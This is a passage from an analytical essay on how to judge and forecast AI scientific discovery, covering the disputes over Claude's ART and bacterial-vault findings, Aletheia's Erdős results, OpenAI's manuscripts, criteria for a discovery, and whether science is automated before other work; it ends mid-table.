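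Mestre's claim that his group found ART first holds if his drafts describe the repeats and the partner gene, even if Claude later found ART independently. The dispute could slow science whoever is right. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to put unpublished results into tools like Claude, and a research assistant is much less useful if its users have to withhold their best ideas from it.

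### Vaults in bacteria and phages

Anthropic's next major biology result, a preprint from early November 2026, includes more laboratory evidence. It is about vaults, hollow protein particles that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986. A human cell can contain thousands of them, but nobody knows what they do. Mice that lack the main vault protein have no obvious health problems.

Researchers already knew that simpler organisms had genes resembling the one for the protein that forms cell structures called vaults, but not whether the proteins from those genes could form vaults too. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) describes how Anthropic's team used Claude to search 15 billion predicted proteins. The search found candidates in 29 major groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) and some phages. Claude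 helped choose 44 genes, which the scientists put into *E. coli*. Fifteen of them yielded protein that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins formed particles resembling vaults.

Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports that electron microscopy of frozen samples confirmed the shape of four vaults, two from bacteria and two from phages. The team then worked out the detailed structure of one phage vault. It contains 96 copies of its protein, compared with 78 in a human vault, and has about 25% more space inside despite being shorter.

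The experiment confirmed that the proteins can assemble into vaults when *E. coli* makes them, but much of what makes ART interesting is still conjecture. The experiment doesn't show that the original bacteria and phages build vaults in nature, or what the vaults would be for. The 29 genes that yielded no usable protein provide no evidence either way.

Claude helped with the laboratory methods as well as the search. The team cut the time to purify the particles from three days to about 90 minutes, and Claude produced the first full structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. But Claude also suggested an additive that interfered with getting DNA into the cells, which delayed the project by two weeks. It also skipped a standard data-processing step and produced an inaccurate map of the structure. People had to correct both mistakes. Counting only the hours saved on successful steps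 would therefore overstate how much the whole project sped up.

Outside scientists mostly credited the experiments more than the search. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas said earlier research had pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and phages, so the real advance was showing that the particles form. Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University thought the project relied on traditional biology at least as much as on AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, was excited by the result but found it hard to say how much was due to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

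Mestre objected to this result too. He said he had been using Claude to develop a program that models how similar proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults, and he considered the overlap suspicious. Anthropic again denied that his work had influenced its own. A second coincidence makes an outside audit more worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence than the first because bacterial and phage vault proteins were already in the literature and anyone could have followed them up.

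## How to decide whether an AI has made a discovery

The disputes over ART and bacterial vaults mixed up novelty (whether the finding was new), significance (how much it mattered) and autonomy (how much of the work Claude did). A result can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it is better to apply them separately, using questions that someone outside the company could answer.

To judge an AI's part in a discovery, a forecaster only needs to find out how much of the work still needed people, and doesn't need to name a single discoverer. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports the view that calling an AI the discoverer misdescribes science, because new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools. That view may well be right about credit.

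### Was it new?

Whether a result appears new depends heavily on who searches for earlier versions of it, and how carefully. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, in December 2025 on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians were able to judge 200 of them and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only if the problem was read in a way Erdős had not intended. Of the remaining 13, nine turned out to have earlier solutions in the literature. The other four were new, though two of them answered only part of a problem.

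According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the first report on the 700 problems classed five solutions as seemingly new. The count has since changed, probably because Feng and colleagues now list Erdős-935 as a rediscovery. They call their classification at best "an upper bound on novelty". A forecasting rule should therefore require a search by people outside the company and allow some time, perhaps a year, for anyone else to produce an earlier source.

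Unpublished work is harder to rule out. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs and saw no sign that it had copied the solutions it rediscovered, but they accept that this doesn't exclude "subconscious plagiarism" from its training data. As with ART, only an outside audit of that data could settle the question.

An AI can also work out a result for itself without being the first to find it. That would count toward a forecast of what AI can do, but less toward a forecast of faster science, because people already had the result.

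### Did it matter?

Feng and colleagues' experts thought none of Aletheia's four new solutions deserved its own paper. The team concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of the 700 problems, apparently without its authors noticing. How long a problem has been open is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

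A problem's fame can also be misleading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how Alpöge used Claude in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a famous statement about when certain equations can be reversed, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

An outsider should ask who the judges are and how long they waited before judging. Judges need to know the field well and have no stake in the company that made the AI. They could also read the AI's result alongside human papers from the same year without knowing which is which. How long they should wait depends on the subject. A number theorist might recognise an important proof within weeks, but nobody can tell how much a new kidney drug target matters until patients have taken a drug that acts on it.

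### How much did the AI do?

To judge how autonomously an AI worked, an outsider needs to know who chose the problem, how often people intervened, who picked out the success from the failures, and who checked it. Feng and colleagues suggest publishing "human-AI interaction cards" that list the important exchanges. Their card for a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in a branch of geometry, contains only three human requests, all of which Aletheia answered correctly.

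The number of interventions means little without their content. One message suggesting the right method could contribute more to a proof than a hundred telling the AI to continue. The cards should therefore include the actual prompts. People's recollections are less reliable, partly because, as Feng and colleagues point out, mathematicians can get more publicity by overstating AI's contribution to their work.

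Feng and colleagues also propose a scale that rates autonomy and significance separately. A result is H if people produced the core mathematics, C if people and AI both made essential contributions, and A if AI produced the core "without any essential human intervention". Significance runs from 0 to 4, where 0 is suitable as a student exercise, 2 is a publishable paper, and 4 is a breakthrough like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They rate the eigenweights paper A2.

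This scale is useful, but its A rating is easier to get than it sounds, because people can choose the problem and select the answer. In the Erdős study, mathematicians discarded about 14 of every 15 answers, and the best results still got an A. The rating fairly describes where those proofs came from, but a system that needs experts to filter its answers this heavily can't do research by itself.

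Other scales put the boundary elsewhere. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a person still provides the research idea and outlines a plan. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) includes a much stricter notion, in which the AI pursues discoveries that it finds interesting itself. It said in April 2026 that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in very restricted searches, although DeepMind's mathematicians had awarded their A2 rating two months earlier. A forecast about "autonomous" discovery could easily be resolved either way unless it specifies a scale and an independent person to apply it.

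### Failed attempts and cost

None of these answers means much unless we know how many attempts the AI made. Suppose a company's AI proposes 200 drug targets, none of which works, and the company tests each one with an experiment that has a 5% false positive rate. About ten will look like discoveries. If the company publishes only those ten, outsiders can't tell that they are flukes.

A Lean proof is valid however many attempts came before it, but the failures help show how capable the system is. OpenAI's AI attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the AI succeeded about 9% of the time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's estimate that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average.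 If failures took as long as successes, the total was about 32 hours per group.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. He is right that the total isn't enough, because a 9% success rate would be astonishing on 4,000 famous problems but much less so on 4,000 obscure ones.

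### Forecasting questions and bets

Existing forecasting questions mostly avoid these difficulties by relying on a public event, but often the wrong one. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) may never resolve, because the rules don't allow an AI to win. Forecasters' median date has been 2045 at one time and 2039 at another. Those dates are hard to interpret, since they combine guesses about AI with guesses about whether the rules will change. Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* resolved cleanly as yes, but only because it was about people, so it provides no evidence about autonomy.

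Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which is about the Millennium Prize Problems, requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the proof to be "published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal". The Riemann proof might never satisfy either condition, because Alpöge steered the work and the proof is too long for any referee to read. If a journal published a shorter explanation written by people, somebody would have to decide whether that explanation counted as the AI's proof.

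The journal condition is also a slow way to check a proof that specialists certified in a day. A better question would use the test of correctness from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and focus on defining "independently".

The Manifold prediction market *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* requires "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field" and excludes "some obscure theorem". It doesn't mention autonomy, so it could resolve as yes for a tool that people built and used, though some traders probably had something else in mind. Before the 2024 prize, traders were already arguing about whether AlphaFold counted.

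In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on a bet that Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with "little or no human involvement". The result of the bet won't settle whether AI has made a discovery, because Brundage could win without this task and Marcus could win even if AI had managed it.

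The judges will also have trouble if they need to rule on that task. They have "broad discretion" and must decide what is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. They could test whether an AI can summarise a film, but nobody can show that a Nobel-level discovery was feasible in 2027 except by making one. The cost limit might also exclude a real success, since OpenAI spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes.

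### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four claims. The Erdős proof is Aletheia's solution to Erdős-1051, a problem about whether certain infinite sums are irrational.

| Case | Novelty | Significance | Autonomy | Failures and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Pass: the test structures were unpublished | Pass: a Nobel Prize followed in four years | Fail: people chose the problem and designed the network for it | Mostly pass: CASP scored the failures too |
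| Erdős-1051 | Probable pass: no earlier proof has come to light | Fail: DeepMind's mathematicians rate it 1, for minor novelty | Partial: AI found the proof, but people set the problem and selected the answer | Mostly pass: results cover all 700 problems, but cost is only relative |
| ART | Disputed: Mestre says his group found it first | Too early: nobody knows what it does | Partial: an agent noticed the repeats, but people narrowed the search and did the laboratory work | Partial: the figures cover only the successful search |
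| OpenAI's manuscripts | Unknown for most | Mixed | Unclear: OpenAI has not published the prompts | Partial: there is a total for attempts, but no list of failures |

The manuscripts vary so much that they shouldn't really share a row. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that only seven of the 30 he looked at in his own field seemed relevant, and one of those seven had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, so correctness is much less of a concern for those. It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae reports that some questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself.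 If it did, those manuscripts would rank higher on autonomy than any other case in the table.

### A sample criterion

A usable criterion has to turn these judgements into a yes or no. Under this one, an AI has made a major discovery if a single result meets five conditions:

1. People independent of the developer have confirmed it, through a machine-checked proof or a repeated experiment.
2. Two outside specialists find no earlier public source, nobody else produces one within a year, and an auditor finds no unpublished source in the training data.
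3. Two years after publication, at least five of seven independent specialists rank it in the top tenth of that year's work in the field.
4. People contributed no essential idea specific to the problem and did not pick the result out from the system's failures. They may carry out experiments that the AI designed.
5. The developer has published the prompts, every attempt and the total cost.

The discovery dates from the day of publication, even though the judges give their verdict later. They also record whether a person or the AI chose the problem. The basic version of the criterion allows either, but the strict version requires the AI to choose it.

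AlphaFold fails the fourth condition because DeepMind's researchers built knowledge about proteins into it, beyond the design work that every AI requires. Erdős-1051 fails on significance and selection. ART can't pass before September 2028, and its result might then depend on whether the clue about partner genes was an essential idea, which reasonable judges could disagree about. The manuscripts all fail for now because OpenAI has not published the prompts, though some may contain important discoveries.

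A drawback of answering "no" when a company keeps information secret is that forecasters are then partly predicting how open companies will be. But the alternative is to trust a company's account of its own success. A reasonable compromise is to answer "no" until the company discloses the information, then backdate the discovery if it meets the criterion.

The criterion needs a plausible candidate, because a test that everything fails might be impossible to pass. Liu describes one from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and many consider it worthy of a top journal. The result could pass the basic version of the criterion in May 2028 if OpenAI discloses the attempts and nobody supplied the approach. It would fail the strict version because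 Erdős chose the problem.

### Prizes, citations and panels

The two-year wait is a compromise between speed and reliability. Prizes are slow, but they are easy to verify and usually come after a field has had time to find mistakes. Metaculus' *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (2021) resolved on the day of the announcement in October 2023 and required no interpretation. However, that prize rewarded mRNA research from 2005, and an 18-year delay would make a milestone useless as a warning.

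Citations build up sooner, and anyone can count them. But they favour large fields, and AI systems that write thousands of papers could inflate one another's citation counts.

Expert panels can decide within weeks, but their members sometimes disagree. In February 2026, mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Feng and colleagues report that experts were unanimous on five of Aletheia's six answers, and that five of seven experts judged the other one correct. In a panel of five drawn at random from those seven, a majority would always have approved the answer, but the chance of at least four approving it would have been only 52%. Experts probably also find it easier to agree on whether a proof is correct than on how much it matters.

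The sample criterion has the same weakness, because one changed vote can reverse a five-to-two decision. Publishing the votes would at least show which decisions were close. A forecasting site could also treat a panel's decision as provisional and let a later panel or prize correct it.

### Single discoveries and rates of progress

A single discovery shows that AI can do something once. PASTA requires science to speed up, so a whole field's rate of progress is the better measure of it.

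Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that AI is solving Erdős problems at a rate of "several a month". This is more informative than a single proof, but it leaves out how many problems AI tried and at what cost. The easiest problems also tend to be solved first, so the rate could drop even while AI improved. A fairer test would use a list of problems chosen in advance and sorted by difficulty, and would give each new system the same budget. Even then, it would cover only questions that somebody had already stated clearly.

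The rate of rare discoveries is hard to measure over short periods because chance strongly affects the count. Amodei guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year. If discoveries occur independently at that average rate, about 26% of years will have two or more, so a doubling of the rate would be very hard to detect in one year. Over ten years, 20 discoveries instead of 10 would be strong evidence that the rate had changed. A tenfold increase, which Amodei thinks powerful AI could achieve, would be obvious almost immediately.

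Smaller results are more common, so researchers can use them to detect a change sooner. For kidney disease, they could count how many new drug targets, whether proposed by a person or an AI, reduce scarring in mice each year, and how many of those later help patients. If the first number rose sharply and the second didn't, AI would have sped up the laboratory work without yet improving treatment.

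## Whether automated science comes before or after general human-level AI

Some forecasters expect AI to automate research while people still do most other jobs. Others expect it to take over most other jobs first, or think the two will happen at about the same time.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. High-level machine intelligence, as Grace and colleagues define it, includes every task in science, so the ability to automate science can't arrive after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. An AI could meet it without being able to do physical tasks such as feeding laboratory mice, so PASTA would probably come later if it includes laboratory work. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give opposite answers. It is more useful to ask whether AI will be able to do science before it can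 do most of the jobs people do now.

### The case for science first

AI could automate science before it matches people at everything, because research doesn't require abilities such as calming a frightened patient or carrying a sofa upstairs. It might not require some abilities that matter in most offices either. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that current systems plausibly don't keep learning on the job as people do and need far more data to learn something new. He wasn't sure that AI would need to overcome either weakness to speed up AI research dramatically. Much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research, and the faster research could then develop the missing abilities.

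In research, a few successes can also make up for many failures. A mathematician can put up with an AI whose proofs are mostly wrong, because the proof checker Lean rejects the bad ones, but nobody would employ a truck driver who crashed on one trip in a hundred. This advantage depends on results being easy to check. If each failure takes two years of mouse experiments, a biologist needs a reliable AI too.

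Research might also be automated before other work because of cost. Suppose an AI worker costs $100 an hour to run. Using it to replace a human AI researcher paid $600,000 a year, or about $300 an hour, would save money, but using it to replace a shop assistant paid $15 an hour would lose money. A junior biologist paid $60,000 a year costs only about $30 an hour, though, so this argument is much stronger for AI research than for science in general.

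AI companies have other reasons to start with their own work. They understand it, they have years of code and experimental records to train on, and they don't need a licence to let an AI do it. A hospital that wanted to replace its surgeons with AI might have the records, but it would lack the other advantages.

Finally, what people find difficult may be a poor guide to what machines find difficult. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at board games while struggling to match a small child's perception and movement. One explanation is that evolution had far longer to refine movement than mathematics. This would fit with the fact that almost everyone can walk across a room, while the best chess players are vastly better than average ones. If so, AI could reach the top of an intellectual profession before it could do physical work such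 as tidying a hotel bedroom.

The AI Futures Project's model fits this view, with a superhuman AI researcher arriving before top-expert-dominating AI. This order is likely almost by definition, because an AI that could match top experts at virtually every cognitive task could also do AI research, unless it cost too much to run. Developers of top-expert-dominating AI would also have to fix weaknesses, such as poor vision, that might hardly matter for AI research.

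The gap could be short, though. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years, and both milestones above fall between them. The ordering also covers only cognitive work, so it doesn't show that AI will be able to do biology before plumbing.

### The case for ordinary jobs first

In their article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They think it rests on mistaking a scientist's job for a long reasoning problem. To test the idea, they took the 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic, mathematics or code. The table gives a shortened description of each task and its importance score from the database.

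| Task | Importance | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Handle toxic materials safely | 92 | No |
| Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | 91 | No |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | 87 | No |
| Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | 87 | No |
| Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes |
| Develop research methods and instruments | 78 | No |
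| Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | 78 | Yes |
| Study animal and human health | 77 | No |
| Write journal articles | 75 | Yes |
| Write grant applications | 75 | Yes |
| Investigate the causes and spread of diseases | 73 | No |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No |
| Confer with health departments and industry on standards | 67 | Yes |
| Advise physicians and researchers | 60 | Yes |

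Only six of the 14 tasks qualify, and only one of the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex computer use, and those that need a person to be present. They found the same pattern. Fully automating research would therefore require AI to handle long projects, work with other people, operate complicated software and manipulate physical objects. They argue that by the time AI could do all that, it would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

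The table is good evidence that scientists do more than solve puzzles. But it doesn't establish the order, because the same test would rule out much of the work in other jobs. A shop assistant has to restock shelves, and an estate agent has to show people round houses. To show that science comes later, Erdil and Barnett would need to show that it demands more than those jobs do. Their argument is strongest when science is compared with routine office work, which involves no manual work and usually has shorter projects.

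The labels are also debatable. Teaching laboratory procedures is labeled "yes", although somebody usually has to demonstrate them, while planning and directing studies is labeled "no", although an AI could do much of it by telling technicians what to do. The finding about the top five tasks also makes the job look more physical than the whole list does. Weighting all 14 tasks by importance lowers the share that needs only reasoning slightly, from 43% to 40%.

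Some of the tasks, such as teaching, may not need to be automated for science to speed up. Erdil and Barnett can fairly reply that decades of partial automation, through better software and laboratory equipment, have not caused an explosion in research. That reply is now weaker for AI research, which has recently sped up at Anthropic, but it still seems right for medicine.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI companies to earn more from automating ordinary office work than from automating research, so companies might automate office work first even if AI were equally good at both.

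### The case for both at once

Erdil and Barnett believe that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs. This is close to the view that the two milestones coincide because science as a whole uses nearly every human ability. Someone has to write the code, repair the microscope, notice that a mouse looks ill, and persuade a hospital to join a trial.

A process can be fully automated only when AI has acquired the last ability the process requires. If that ability is dexterity, for both laboratory work and ordinary manual work, science and the rest of the economy would be fully automated at the same time, however early AI mastered statistics or bookkeeping. If it is the judgement to choose good research questions, science would be fully automated after most other work. If AI masters both early but people still insist on human nurses and teachers, science would be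 fully automated first.

One objection to this view is that laboratories can change to suit machines. A robot doing electrical work in a house would have to handle whatever is behind the walls, but a laboratory can put its samples in standard trays and its instruments within reach of a robotic arm, as Ginkgo Bioworks did for the experiments that GPT-5 designed. Laboratory science might therefore need less dexterity from AI than it needs from people. This approach works less well for experiments on mice and for unfamiliar experiments that need equipment nobody has standardised.

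Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence for simultaneous progress. They distinguish "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it improves steadily across many. They found mostly rising tides in their data on text-based work. If this continues, an AI good enough to do a scientist's desk work will probably be good at most other desk work too. But their data ends in 2025 and they used a low standard of quality, so their results can't show whether AI has since moved ahead at the highest level of a few subjects, as proponents of the science-first view expect.

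### What AI researchers have predicted

In surveys, AI researchers mostly predict that research will be automated late. Respondents to the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) predicted that AI research would be automated decades after machines could do every task, the contradiction Karnofsky noticed. Their combined forecast for the automation of all occupations was even later, 122 years after the survey.

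In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science with 77 and healthcare with 56. This partly supports the view that automated science comes later, but the respondents were all AI researchers, and people know the difficult parts of their own job better than those of other jobs. They had also just answered a question about when AI would replace AI researchers, which may have put that occupation in their minds.

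The same survey included dates for particular tasks, which are easier to compare with what happened. These are the combined forecasts for when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each one:

| Task | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
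| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

So respondents expected a robot electrician about ten years before an AI that could solve a Millennium problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey. It doesn't quite meet the survey's definition, which allows no further human input once the AI has a list of problems. OpenAI's researchers moved agents between problems and passed ideas around. Even so, the forecast order now looks wrong in the direction the science-first view would predict.

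A newer survey from the same series doesn't correct for this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 1,580 researchers answered it in December 2024, long before the recent proofs. They expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The 56-year gap between two nearly equivalent events is a good reason not to rely on these surveys for the order of milestones. The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences the survey drew on.

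A small poll from October 2026 suggests that researchers now see little difference in timing. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI and about AI that can improve itself with little human help. About 47% thought AGI already existed or would within two years, and about 48%, or one more person, thought the same of self-improving AI. The poll had few respondents and defined AGI loosely, so it is only slight evidence that the milestones will coincide.

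Respondents may also distinguish between doing science and speeding it up. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of an explosive improvement in technology two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance after 30 years. Many respondents seem to expect something, perhaps experiments or factories, to hold technology back for years after machines can do every task. A science milestone that requires a large speed-up, as PASTA does, could therefore come well after machines match people at everything.

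### Different sciences, different dates

The question has no single answer because different sciences need different abilities.

AI will probably automate mathematics and AI research before most ordinary jobs. Neither field requires manual labor, and AI can check much of its own work in both. The case is stronger for mathematics, because its progress doesn't depend on expensive experiments. AI may remain weak at choosing worthwhile problems in both fields.

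The order is less clear for **computational science**, such as climate modelling or analysing genetic data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that experts disagreed about whether AI's gains in reasoning would extend beyond mathematics and programming, because most of the evidence came from those two fields. Later results in theoretical physics and the search that found ART suggest that the gains extend at least somewhat further. But no tool can check an analysis of a messy dataset the way Lean checks a proof, and the statements in Kosmos's reports were least accurate when they combined data with the literature. Computational science resembles difficult office work, so AI may well learn to do both at about the same time.

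**Laboratory science** will probably be automated after most office work, because it needs robots as well as everything that computational science needs. Whether it is automated before most manual work depends largely on how far laboratories can reorganise around machines. Routine tests on cells in small wells could be automated long before a robot can wire a house, but surgery on mice might not be.

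Clinical research seems likely to be automated last. It needs doctors who can examine patients, patients who agree to take part, and regulators who accept the results. If the milestone requires only the ability to do the research, AI could reach it in this field years before any hospital lets AI run a trial.

PASTA covers all of these sciences, so it can't arrive until the last essential one is automated. OpenAI's automated AI researcher requires automating only AI research, so a forecaster could consistently expect it before most office jobs disappear and PASTA afterwards.

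### The evidence from 2026

Rapid progress in mathematics and coding makes it very hard to defend the view that all science will be automated late. AI helped settle two of the most famous problems in mathematics while people were still doing nearly all the world's ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett expected disruptive waves of job losses before AI transformed science. In mathematics, AI's advances came before any such waves, but AI has not transformed science as a whole, so their prediction could still prove right.

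Elsewhere, the evidence supports them more. People did the laboratory work on both ART and vaults, and Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from researchers using AI as an assistant. But this doesn't show that biology will be automated after ordinary work, because people still do most ordinary work too.

The slow adoption of AI by many firms also does little to settle which will come first. A firm may lack the data, staff or confidence to use a system that could already do the work. In AI as Normal Technology's 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University said that AI was affecting software engineers and AI researchers first, but argued that no milestone reached in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, employment figures could show research changing first simply because AI companies are quick to use their own products.

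A better test would give the same AI system both scientific research and ordinary jobs in the same year. It could choose and complete 20 research projects in each of several sciences, with independent specialists judging the results. It could also spend a month in each of 20 randomly chosen jobs, using robots where necessary, with employers judging whether it did everything they expect of a competent person.

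If AI succeeded in the research projects but failed at most of the jobs, that would favour the science-first view, especially if some of the projects were in biology. Another success in mathematics alone would add little, since the other two views are already weakest there. Erdil and Barnett's view would gain support if AI managed most of the jobs but specialists kept rejecting its research.

If automated science and general human-level AI coincide, the system should fall short of both for the same reason, such as forgetting what it learned the week before, and a later version that fixed the problem should improve on both. The reasons for failure would therefore be worth recording as carefully as the scores.

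## Objections to automated science as a milestone

Testing one AI on both research projects and ordinary jobs would show which it could do first. Some critics think a date for automated science would still be of little use. They doubt that an AI can be said to make a discovery, that more research means more progress, that progress depends mainly on ideas, or that the milestone would come early enough to help people prepare.

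### Who makes a discovery

Discoveries usually take several people and several years. CRISPR gene editing, for example, came from several groups' work over 25 years, and nobody can say which group discovered it or when. If that is normal, there may be no good answer to whether or when an AI made a discovery.

In the dispute over ART, James O'Donnell, whose article MIT Technology Review Japan carried, objects to calling an AI the discoverer. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), he accepts that narrowing down the candidates is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. But once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, they can only answer "breakthrough or bust".

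David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute makes a broader objection in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). He thinks AI scientists only simulate or approximate the "full-blown shared practice of science".

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman defend giving AI credit for discoveries. They argue that a discoverer is whoever succeeds in revealing or closing a gap in knowledge, and that this doesn't require deep expertise. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year PhD student, noticed a strange, regular signal in radio telescope readings. She couldn't explain it, but she kept collecting data, and Antony Hewish and others worked out that it came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. Duede and Friedman think she clearly discovered pulsars, whereas the farmers who dug up pieces of China's Terracotta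 Army while making a well were only lucky.

Duede and Friedman's main AI example is FunSearch, whose discoveries include a new rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. They credit the AI because its human developers "could not have gotten there alone". By that standard, the telescope should get credit for the pulsar, since Bell Burnell couldn't have found it without one, but nobody credits the telescope. Duede and Friedman answer that a calculator only speeds up work that people could in principle do themselves, but people could in principle have found the packing rule too.

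They also concede that a discoverer may need some standing in the scientific community, which current AI systems mostly lack, and that the real discoverer may sometimes be a group of people and AIs. They see this as a social convention that could change.

The collective nature of science matters little to a forecaster who asks only how much of the work still needs people. Karnofsky defined PASTA in those terms. The objection is much stronger against questions like "When will an AI make a Nobel-level discovery?"

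Part of Leslie's point still holds. Duede and Friedman note that when scientists have to explain why their results matter, they do some of the work of sorting important results from unimportant ones before anyone else has to look. An AI that produced results but couldn't explain why they matter would leave all of that sorting to its readers.

### More papers and less progress

That burden on readers is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers scientists publish each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress seems to have been constant or slowing. For example, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the earlier ones about as important as the later ones. Of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970, 90%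 were less than about 20 years old, but by 2015 that share had fallen to 50%.

These measures all have flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The fall from 90% to 50% might only mean that scientists take longer to recognise great work, and the AlphaFold paper doesn't count as "disruptive" by one popular measure.

One objection is that the volume of scientific papers may itself be slowing progress. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. As the number grows, readers rely on the famous ones and are more likely to miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which discourages risky projects that might produce one good paper after years of work. If this is right, AI that writes papers faster will slow progress further.

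Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could slow science in other ways even if this explanation is wrong:

- Researchers may use AI badly. Machine-learning mistakes had affected over 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. A separate review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.
- Good predictions can keep a bad theory alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. Greater accuracy would never have led them to put the Sun at the centre.
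- Solving problems can empty a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that graduate students stopped studying them. Interesting questions remained, but his proofs were hard to follow and there seemed to be little credit left to win.

Thurston's story fits mathematicians' complaint that AI companies announce proofs nobody understands. It is less relevant to the kidney project, where patients would benefit from a drug even if nobody could fully explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that results matter more than understanding in some fields, such as weather forecasting.

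*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of these effects. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as having used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. On a sample of papers, its classifications mostly matched those of human experts.

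To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to map each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of samples of AI papers with that of samples of other papers.

| Measure | AI users or AI papers compared with others |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher each year | 3.02 times as many |
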